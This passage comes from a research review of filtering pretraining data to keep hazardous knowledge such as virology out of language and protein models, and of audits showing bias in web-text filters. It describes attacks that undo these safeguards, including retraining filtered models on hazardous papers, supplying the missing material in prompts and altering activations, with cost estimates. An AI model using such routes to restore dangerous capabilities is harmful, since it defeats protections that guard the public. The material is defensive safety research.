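With β = 0.05, a loss 10% above the baseline gives about a 7-fold slowdown, and a loss 50% above it gives about a 3,300-fold slowdown. The 7,000-fold figure also appears to rest on extrapolation, because the largest model had only about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and, with training data scaled in proportion, would have used only about 900 times as much compute.

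The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance level on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on less closely related subjects. When the models answered health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

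Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison in *DETER* with models of up to one billion parameters. They also added suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss on correct exam answers, compared with no filtering. Both filters removed 20% of the tokens.

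| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

All three methods damaged biology much more than other non-medical subjects. Token filtering removed over twice as much medical knowledge as document filtering, but also over twice as much biology. The ratio of medicine lost to biology lost was therefore about three to one for both, compared with about seven to one for suppression. A developer who switches to token filtering to remove more of a subject should expect more damage to related subjects. These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the two kinds of filtering at equal medical loss.

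### Larger models and worse labels

The larger Rathi and Radford's models were, the further filtering put them behind unfiltered models of the same size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models depend more on text about the subject to improve further.

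But the trend is relative to an unfiltered model, which also improves with scale. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger filtered models are still better at the missing subject in absolute terms. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous knowledge can't assume that a filter becomes safer with scale.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the trend on real dual-use data, with protein models of five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, and the score was the predictions' rank correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

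The filter's selectivity was good on average, but most of the effect came from one group of viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's extra error in predicting viral sequences. In the mutation task, the correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered model may have learned little about that family, since filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that model predicted best. A good average doesn't guarantee that a filter has affected a particular pathogen.

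Labelling errors can also weaken a filter. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained new models on data filtered with those labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, although further increases had smaller and smaller effects. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to discard nearly all the medical text, but this also discards a lot of harmless text. In these experiments, larger models could still learn much of the retain domain from the remaining text, but aggressive filtering reduced performance on everything. Coarse labels caused fewer problems than wrong labels. A token classifier trained on sentence or document labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token labels.

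Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with scale might eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at detecting abuse, and a model that has read almost nothing about medicine might similarly fail to recognise the medical questions it is supposed to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

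The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model that had seen medical tokens but had not learned to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to tell them apart.

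The researchers think the placeholder model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising abuse is harder because a model trained without toxic documents has still seen most of the same words in harmless contexts. This explanation fits their finding that probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

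That weakness matters in virology, where a developer may want a model to answer some questions and refuse others. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model needs to know the hazardous material to do this well. They continued pretraining existing models on virology text, with a marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never gives the marker to the public.

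With Qwen2.5-14B, the marker method lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The average on ordinary MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP biology score further, to 1.9%, but the MMLU average fell to 47.9%. The model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions after refusal training, compared with 33 after the marker method.

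The researchers also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

None of the models in this study was trained on filtered data, so the results don't show that filtering would do worse. The method also leaves the knowledge in the model, and Lee, Han and Yun assume that outsiders never get the weights. Their findings are compatible with those of Rathi and Radford, because a model can learn to refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it, but probably needs to know the subject to refuse only part of it.

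### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer can also let a model learn a dangerous subject in a separate part of the network and delete that part afterwards. Shilov and colleagues call their version of this idea selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The label on each text determined which parameters learned from it:

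| Text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Active, learn | Active, do not learn |
| Labelled as not biology | Switched off | Active, learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, learn | Active, learn |

The researchers switch off the reserved parameters for some of the text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, they set those parameters to zero.

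This method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly updates those parameters, so removing them also removes much of what the model learned from that text. With filtering, a missed document updates the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues measured the difference with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. In tests with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less. However, two languages are probably easier to separate than two sciences because they share fewer words.

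For Wikipedia, the researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each loss into the computing an ordinary model would need to reach it. In the table, 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less computing.

| Subject | Weak filter | Gradient masking | Strict filter |
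|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Neighbouring sciences | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | 5% | −15% |

The negative numbers are improvements. The filtered models trained for just as long, so they saw more general text in place of what was removed. Gradient masking was clearly better than the strict filter, since it removed more biology and preserved more of the neighbouring sciences. Whether it was better than the weak filter is less obvious. It raised the share of biology removed from 95% to 99%, but the model also lost a good deal of medicine, chemistry and earth science. That trade would be worthwhile only if the last few percent of biology were dangerous.

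Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic to extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds one small module per subject to every layer of the model. With four subjects, part of each layer computes

E₁(h) + m₁A₁(h) + m₂A₂(h) + m₃A₃(h) + m₄A₄(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is the ordinary component, each A is a module, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

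During training on virology text, both the ordinary parameters and the virology module were active. The module learned from every virology batch, but in the main experiment the ordinary parameters learned from only about half of them. The ordinary parameters learned from every batch of general text. In about a fifth of those general batches, a randomly chosen module was also active, so that the model would work with or without it.

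One training run with four switches gives 16 (2⁴) possible configurations, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. A company could offer a vetted laboratory a version with virology and give everyone else a version without it.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

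GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. The GRAM model still predicted the forgotten subjects as well as an ordinary model of the same size 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. These compute ratios of 0.60 and 0.85, where lower is better, are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, which comes from comparing models of different sizes.

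Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the performance gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. The 2-billion and 5-billion models were each trained only once. The largest model did unexpectedly well on retained virology, but the researchers attribute this to their choice of settings and don't expect it to persist with better settings.

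Training a model on filtered data and then adding a small adapter for each dangerous subject is simpler and did nearly as well in many of these tests. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. The researchers don't know how post-training would affect the separation in either method. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

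### Indirect measures, stand-ins and entangled subjects

Most of these results measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues, for instance, considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP. A higher loss on biology articles shows that a model knows less biology, but it doesn't show whether the model could still help someone grow a virus.

Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. Lee, Han and Yun gave open-ended versions of the hazardous questions to a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. The model answered only 8.4% correctly, but at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses, because a wrong answer can still contain a dangerous procedure or quantity. Nobody has reported the same check on the filtered models described here.

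The stand-in subjects probably make filtering look more selective than it would be for weapons. Medicine is a large field with a distinctive vocabulary. Biology made up almost 4% of the text in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which they say is likely more than the share of dangerous text in real corpora. Weapons knowledge is a small part of biology and chemistry, and it uses the same terms as vaccine research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

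Cybersecurity is an especially hard case, because someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if two capabilities overlap enough, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

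Removing text can also fail because the model infers the missing facts from other text. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own small set of neurons, drawn from a shared pool. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. But the model could still predict some facts that no other article stated. A model retrained without the article could too, presumably by inferring them from related articles. It is still unknown whether models can acquire dangerous capabilities this way from text that a filter correctly classified as harmless.

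## Retraining and context tests: how long the removal lasts

Even if a filter keeps a subject out of a model during pretraining, someone can later retrain the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls retraining and can screen prompts and answers. It gives up both kinds of control if it publishes the weights, and it can't recall the copies if a safeguard turns out to be weak.

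Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open-weight models roughly matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Some developers have cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The strength of that justification depends on how hard the filtering is to undo.

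### Measuring the cost of recovery

The usual experiment starts with two models that had the same training, except that one learned from filtered data. Researchers retrain the filtered model on the missing subject until it does as well there as the unfiltered one. They report the cost in tokens, as a share of the original pretraining, in arithmetic operations or in money. A common rule of thumb connects these measures:

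operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed, or roughly $3.30 per exaFLOP.

### Hazardous biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran what was then the longest retraining attack on a safeguard of this kind. A language model built the filter's word list by extracting key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then checked the documents the list flagged. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model on the filtered data.

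The "strong" filter discarded every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but also used the classifier in midtraining, so it discarded only 5.0% of those documents. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. They were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the biology questions in WMDP.

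Those questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to work on biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of the test. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The second had 1,076 questions, and the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version.

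Filtering hardly changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall decline in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material, though they mention in their blog post that the strong filter lowered MMLU scores slightly.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. The exam questions came from the same collection of papers, so the attacker had nearly ideal material. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of retraining, and scores returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models' scores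 also rose, but they ended noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The researchers conclude that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the post-training safeguards.

The filtered models' scores did rise after further training, so co-author Stephen Casper put it too strongly when he said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The blog post is more careful, calling the result resistance rather than robustness and saying that enough high-quality data would probably defeat the filter. The hope is that the filter holds against people with little data.

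One attack overcame the filtering on multiple-choice questions by altering the models' activations directly. It failed when the models could not compare answer options, so it may have made them better at guessing from the options without restoring the filtered knowledge. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave better protection against this attack and against prompts containing a few worked examples.

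O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the results into midtraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Researchers who think filtering suits precise knowledge better than dispositions looked for support by testing another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of bad examples could still bring out harmful behaviour. The comparison gives their view some support, but it involves different models, filters and attacks, so it can't show that the type of harm made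 the difference.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model may not know a fact but still understand it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Circuit breaking was much more effective in this test because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But no safeguard, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

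The test was deliberately easy, since each abstract contained the answer and a reader with no expertise could find it. The test shows that filtered models can still read technical biology, but it doesn't show that they could combine several papers into a workable plan.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. It would add more if it could explain papers that the person would not understand. A capable model may be able to do this even after filtering removes facts, because its general skill at reading and reasoning comes from all its training text.

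The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for users it trusts. GRAM's removable modules serve a similar purpose, but a database would not require the company to change how it trains the model.

### Viral proteins

Specialised biology models are a harder case for filtering, because developers usually publish their weights and the models are small enough to retrain with little compute. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained the filtered genome model Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its abilities. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that retraining could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have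 done without filtering, so retraining it could not show how much of the lost ability had come back. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at AISI and partner institutions published a study of protein models that included an unfiltered version at every size.

These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as BERT fills in hidden words. The researchers tried four filters:

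- all viral proteins and close relatives of them from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells
- proteins from viruses that infect humans

The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries, 42 times as many as the narrowest, which removed 0.11%. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did, so most of the effect came from a very small part of the data.

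Filtering mainly harmed performance on viral proteins. It changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size. In the largest model, the rank correlation between mutation predictions and laboratory results fell for viral proteins but not for others. That model also became 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, while its accuracy on other proteins rose slightly.

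Retraining on the missing sequences reversed almost all of this. The table shows the cost of restoring the models' ability to predict sequences after the broadest filter, measured on a group made up mainly of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Costs for the smaller models are calculated at the same rate as for the largest.

| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate price |
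|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Restoring mutation predictions took less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model. Retraining slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while the loss on viral proteins fell by about 0.4.

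Retraining on data that the filter had allowed could also undo part of its effect. Maiwald and colleagues retrained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of tests, retraining closed 33% of the gap. O'Brien's filtered models had learned nothing about hazardous biology from Wikipedia text, but these protein measurements are much closer to the material that was filtered out.

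The researchers trained each model only once. They tried only one kind of attack, and others may require fewer resources. Their scores measure predictions about proteins, and no established benchmark converts such scores into a risk of harm.

### A large relative advantage and a low price

Safeguards added after pretraining leave most of the knowledge in place, as preference training left GPT2's toxic vectors in place, so retraining only has to uncover it. A filtered model has to learn the material. Maiwald and colleagues describe the resulting advantage as orders of magnitude in computing, but its size varies a good deal between experiments:

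| Study | Comparison | Extra retraining needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered documents against circuit breaking | more than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford, largest models | Tokens replaced by placeholders against unlearning | 13 times |
| Rathi and Radford, largest models | Learning skipped on flagged tokens against unlearning | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford, largest models | Filtered documents against unlearning | 1.5 times |

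Document filtering did much better in one study than in the other, perhaps partly because they measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues used an exam, while Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicted medical articles. A model can improve at prediction by picking up the articles' style and vocabulary before it has learned much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured prediction, and their largest document-filtered model matched the unfiltered one after retraining on only 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel and far too little to teach medicine.

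Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps raised the number of training tokens needed to undo the safeguard more than 20-fold, to 2.09 million. For a model with one billion parameters, training on that many tokens takes about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which would still cost only about 4 cents at the protein study's rate.

The same applies to the much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance*. By the rule of thumb, retraining 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, which costs about 42 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about 50 dollars for one run, based on the chip time that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable data. But the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after that run, so it did not fully reverse the safeguard. Full recovery might cost more than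 100 dollars, though ten times as much training would cost only about 500 dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that collecting good retraining text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

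Most of the relevant viral protein sequences are public, so someone who wants to retrain a filtered model on them can easily get the data. A filter protects best when the missing material is scarce, secret or hard for non-experts to recognise. If anyone can download the material, the filter mainly stops people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

The protein study also offers some support for controlling access to data. When the researchers filtered out only some virus families, the 650-million-parameter model stayed about as good at predicting the other families, but it didn't make up for the missing ones by learning from those that remained. Restricting new data about a few dangerous viruses could therefore limit what models learn about them without much loss elsewhere, as long as the data are not already public.

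### Recovery cost in larger models

Whether filtering becomes harder or easier to undo as models grow depends partly on the unit of measurement. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, trained each of their document-filtered models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also trained on more text.

| Cost of recovery | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
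| Tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 | down by about a quarter |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.006% | 0.0005% | down about 12-fold |
| Operations | 9 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | up about 7-fold |

An attacker needs more compute to recover what was removed from a larger model, but pretraining compute grows faster with model size. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took a falling share of pretraining compute as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. The share fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so filtering's advantage increased.

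Roland and colleagues report that larger filtered models resist retraining better, which seems to contradict this. However, they retrained every model on the same sample of about half a million tokens, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data. Their result shows that a small, fixed amount of data has less effect on a larger model, but not how much data full recovery would take.

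The protein study's results conflict more directly with those of the language studies. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from each retraining step but had a larger gap to close, and on balance needed more tokens. All their models had the same amount of pretraining, so retraining also rose as a share of pretraining. The increase is clear up to 650 million parameters but uncertain beyond that. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of retraining and the next largest needed 4.1 to 4.6, but the largest also uses 4.1 times as much computing per token. Retraining the smaller model on the same number of tokens as the largest would take 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs. That range includes what the smaller model needed, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens.

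In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) separated the effect of size from that of general ability by withholding the training signal for single skills and restoring it at different stages of training. One group of chess models learned only from games in which no king was ever in check. When a king was in check for the first time, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as normally trained models (68% to 71%). Training on games without check had taught them much of the skill, but they were still much worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones.

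The better a model was in general, the less text it needed to acquire the missing skill. Marosi and Antal measure skill in log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives to correct answers. Let s be the amount by which a normally trained model of the same size and general ability exceeds the target level. For chess, the tokens needed, as a fraction of what a new model would need, were roughly

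0.3 × 10^(−s)

If the target is 75% and the normally trained model reaches 90%, then s is about 1.1 and the fraction is 2.4%. If the normally trained model reaches 97%, the fraction falls to about 0.1%. The relationship was similar for web text.

Models with 7 billion parameters behaved much the same way. Marosi and Antal trained two of them without the signal for national capitals. After they restored the signal, the final versions needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens a new model would need. Early versions of the same models never reached the target in the time allowed. This suggests that a filter of fixed quality will protect future models less well, at least when the attacker has the data.

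The chess experiments also confirm the advantage of never teaching a skill over removing it later. Models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. After one form of unlearning, the skill came back within 12 steps of training on other positions, while the models that had never learned it barely changed.

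Marosi and Antal suggest that the attack in *Deep Ignorance* may have been too short, since its 300 million tokens were only 0.055% of what the model had seen in pretraining. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen little of the programming language Rust and continued training it on an ordinary mixture of text, about 0.22% of it Rust, for up to 13% of its training tokens. The share of its Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. But the Rust text came to only about 0.03% of the model's training tokens, a smaller share than the biology text that failed to bring the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* level with the unfiltered one. The length of the attack therefore can't fully explain the difference. Rust may be easier to recover, because it resembles other programming languages that the model already knew, and because the filter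 had left 3% of the Rust text in place.

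## Deployed systems: what filters discarded and what developers report

Maiwald, O'Brien and their colleagues could measure what filtering did because they trained unfiltered models for comparison. Outside researchers rarely have an unfiltered version of a commercial model. But if the developer has published the filter or described it well enough to copy, they can run it on web text and examine what it discards.

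### The word list behind C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, the corpus on which Welbl, Longpre and Li and their colleagues trained models. C4's makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and removed fragments, placeholder text and pages that weren't in English. They also removed every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene words, which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested searches.

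The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The discarded documents were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that discards a document for a single match removes long documents more often.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among documents that mentioned an identity, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed some harmless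 writing, such as discussions of same-sex marriage, although most of that small sample was offensive or sexual.

The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. The classifier, which other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, guesses the variety of English in a text.

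These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the classifier often mislabels web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of African American English check C4 documents that the classifier had labeled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

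A second test by Deas and colleagues is better evidence that the list removed real dialect. They used a program that detects 17 grammatical features of African American English, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Every feature was rarer in the filtered corpus than in the unfiltered one.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. Deas and colleagues found some benefit in this list, since it removed many texts that the native speakers considered stereotyping or unfit for a model to generate. But the speakers judged 24.5% of the remaining dialect texts stereotyping and 28.9% unfit. They seldom agreed with one another on either question, which suggests that a better list would not resolve which texts to remove.

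### The quality filter behind GPT-3

GPT-3's developers filtered web pages with a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They kept the pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They could compare the scores with census data because the schools' locations were known.

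Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small by itself, but they add up. The example below compares two invented schools, using the effects that the researchers estimated:

| | School A | School B | Difference in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | 0% | 70% | 4.8 points |
| Adults with a college degree | 60% | 20% | 2.4 points |
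| Median home value | $800,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 points |
| Number of students | 2,000 | 500 | 1.2 points |

School A's articles would score about 10 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. But such factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The school comparison did not control for subject, so part of the gap may come from what students in different places write about.

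Gururangan and colleagues also asked whether the score measures quality as people usually judge it. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the score much better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The researchers conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of texts as examples of quality favours some people's way of writing.

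### Audits of recent web text

Developers now use many other filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on samples from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They identified the people named in each text and grouped them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" groups include people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. For five of the filters, the table shows how many of the sentences naming each group were removed.

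| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

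Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and profanity-check. Both quality filters, however, removed a larger share of the sentences about men, and they removed far more text than the other two. A corpus that went through both kinds of filter could end up with a higher proportion of sentences about women than the raw web has.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 recent language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages that the tweet-trained classifier had confidently labelled African American English or White-aligned. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American English pages. The classifier's mistakes weaken this result too. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters modelled partly on Wikipedia, though one might have expected these to be among the worst. Most of the filters also rated transcripts of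 real conversations above song lyrics and tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may affect how much African American English a corpus contains more than the filters do.

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers while an assistant is running. C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% of sentences about women, compared with 47% for men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern.

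These figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people or women a filter would remove. Within that group, a high share for one filter may just mean that the others flagged less. A list of slurs, for example, flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people.

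Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text is probably lower. These decisions are hard to make. For example, the students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because they treated women as commodities, but keep others because removing them would make sex workers invisible in the data.

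Each guardrail also marked as unsafe between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, often for reasons, such as privacy, that the filters do not cover.

### Women in an image generator's output

An audit can show what a filter removed from a corpus but not how the model changed, because a model may learn enough about a group from the remaining text. To measure the effect, a developer has to train two models in the same way, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. OpenAI did this in 2022 while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2.

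According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company set its classifiers to catch nearly all violent and sexual images in the training data, even if that meant many false alarms, because it considered adding knowledge later easier than making a model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed broke no rule.

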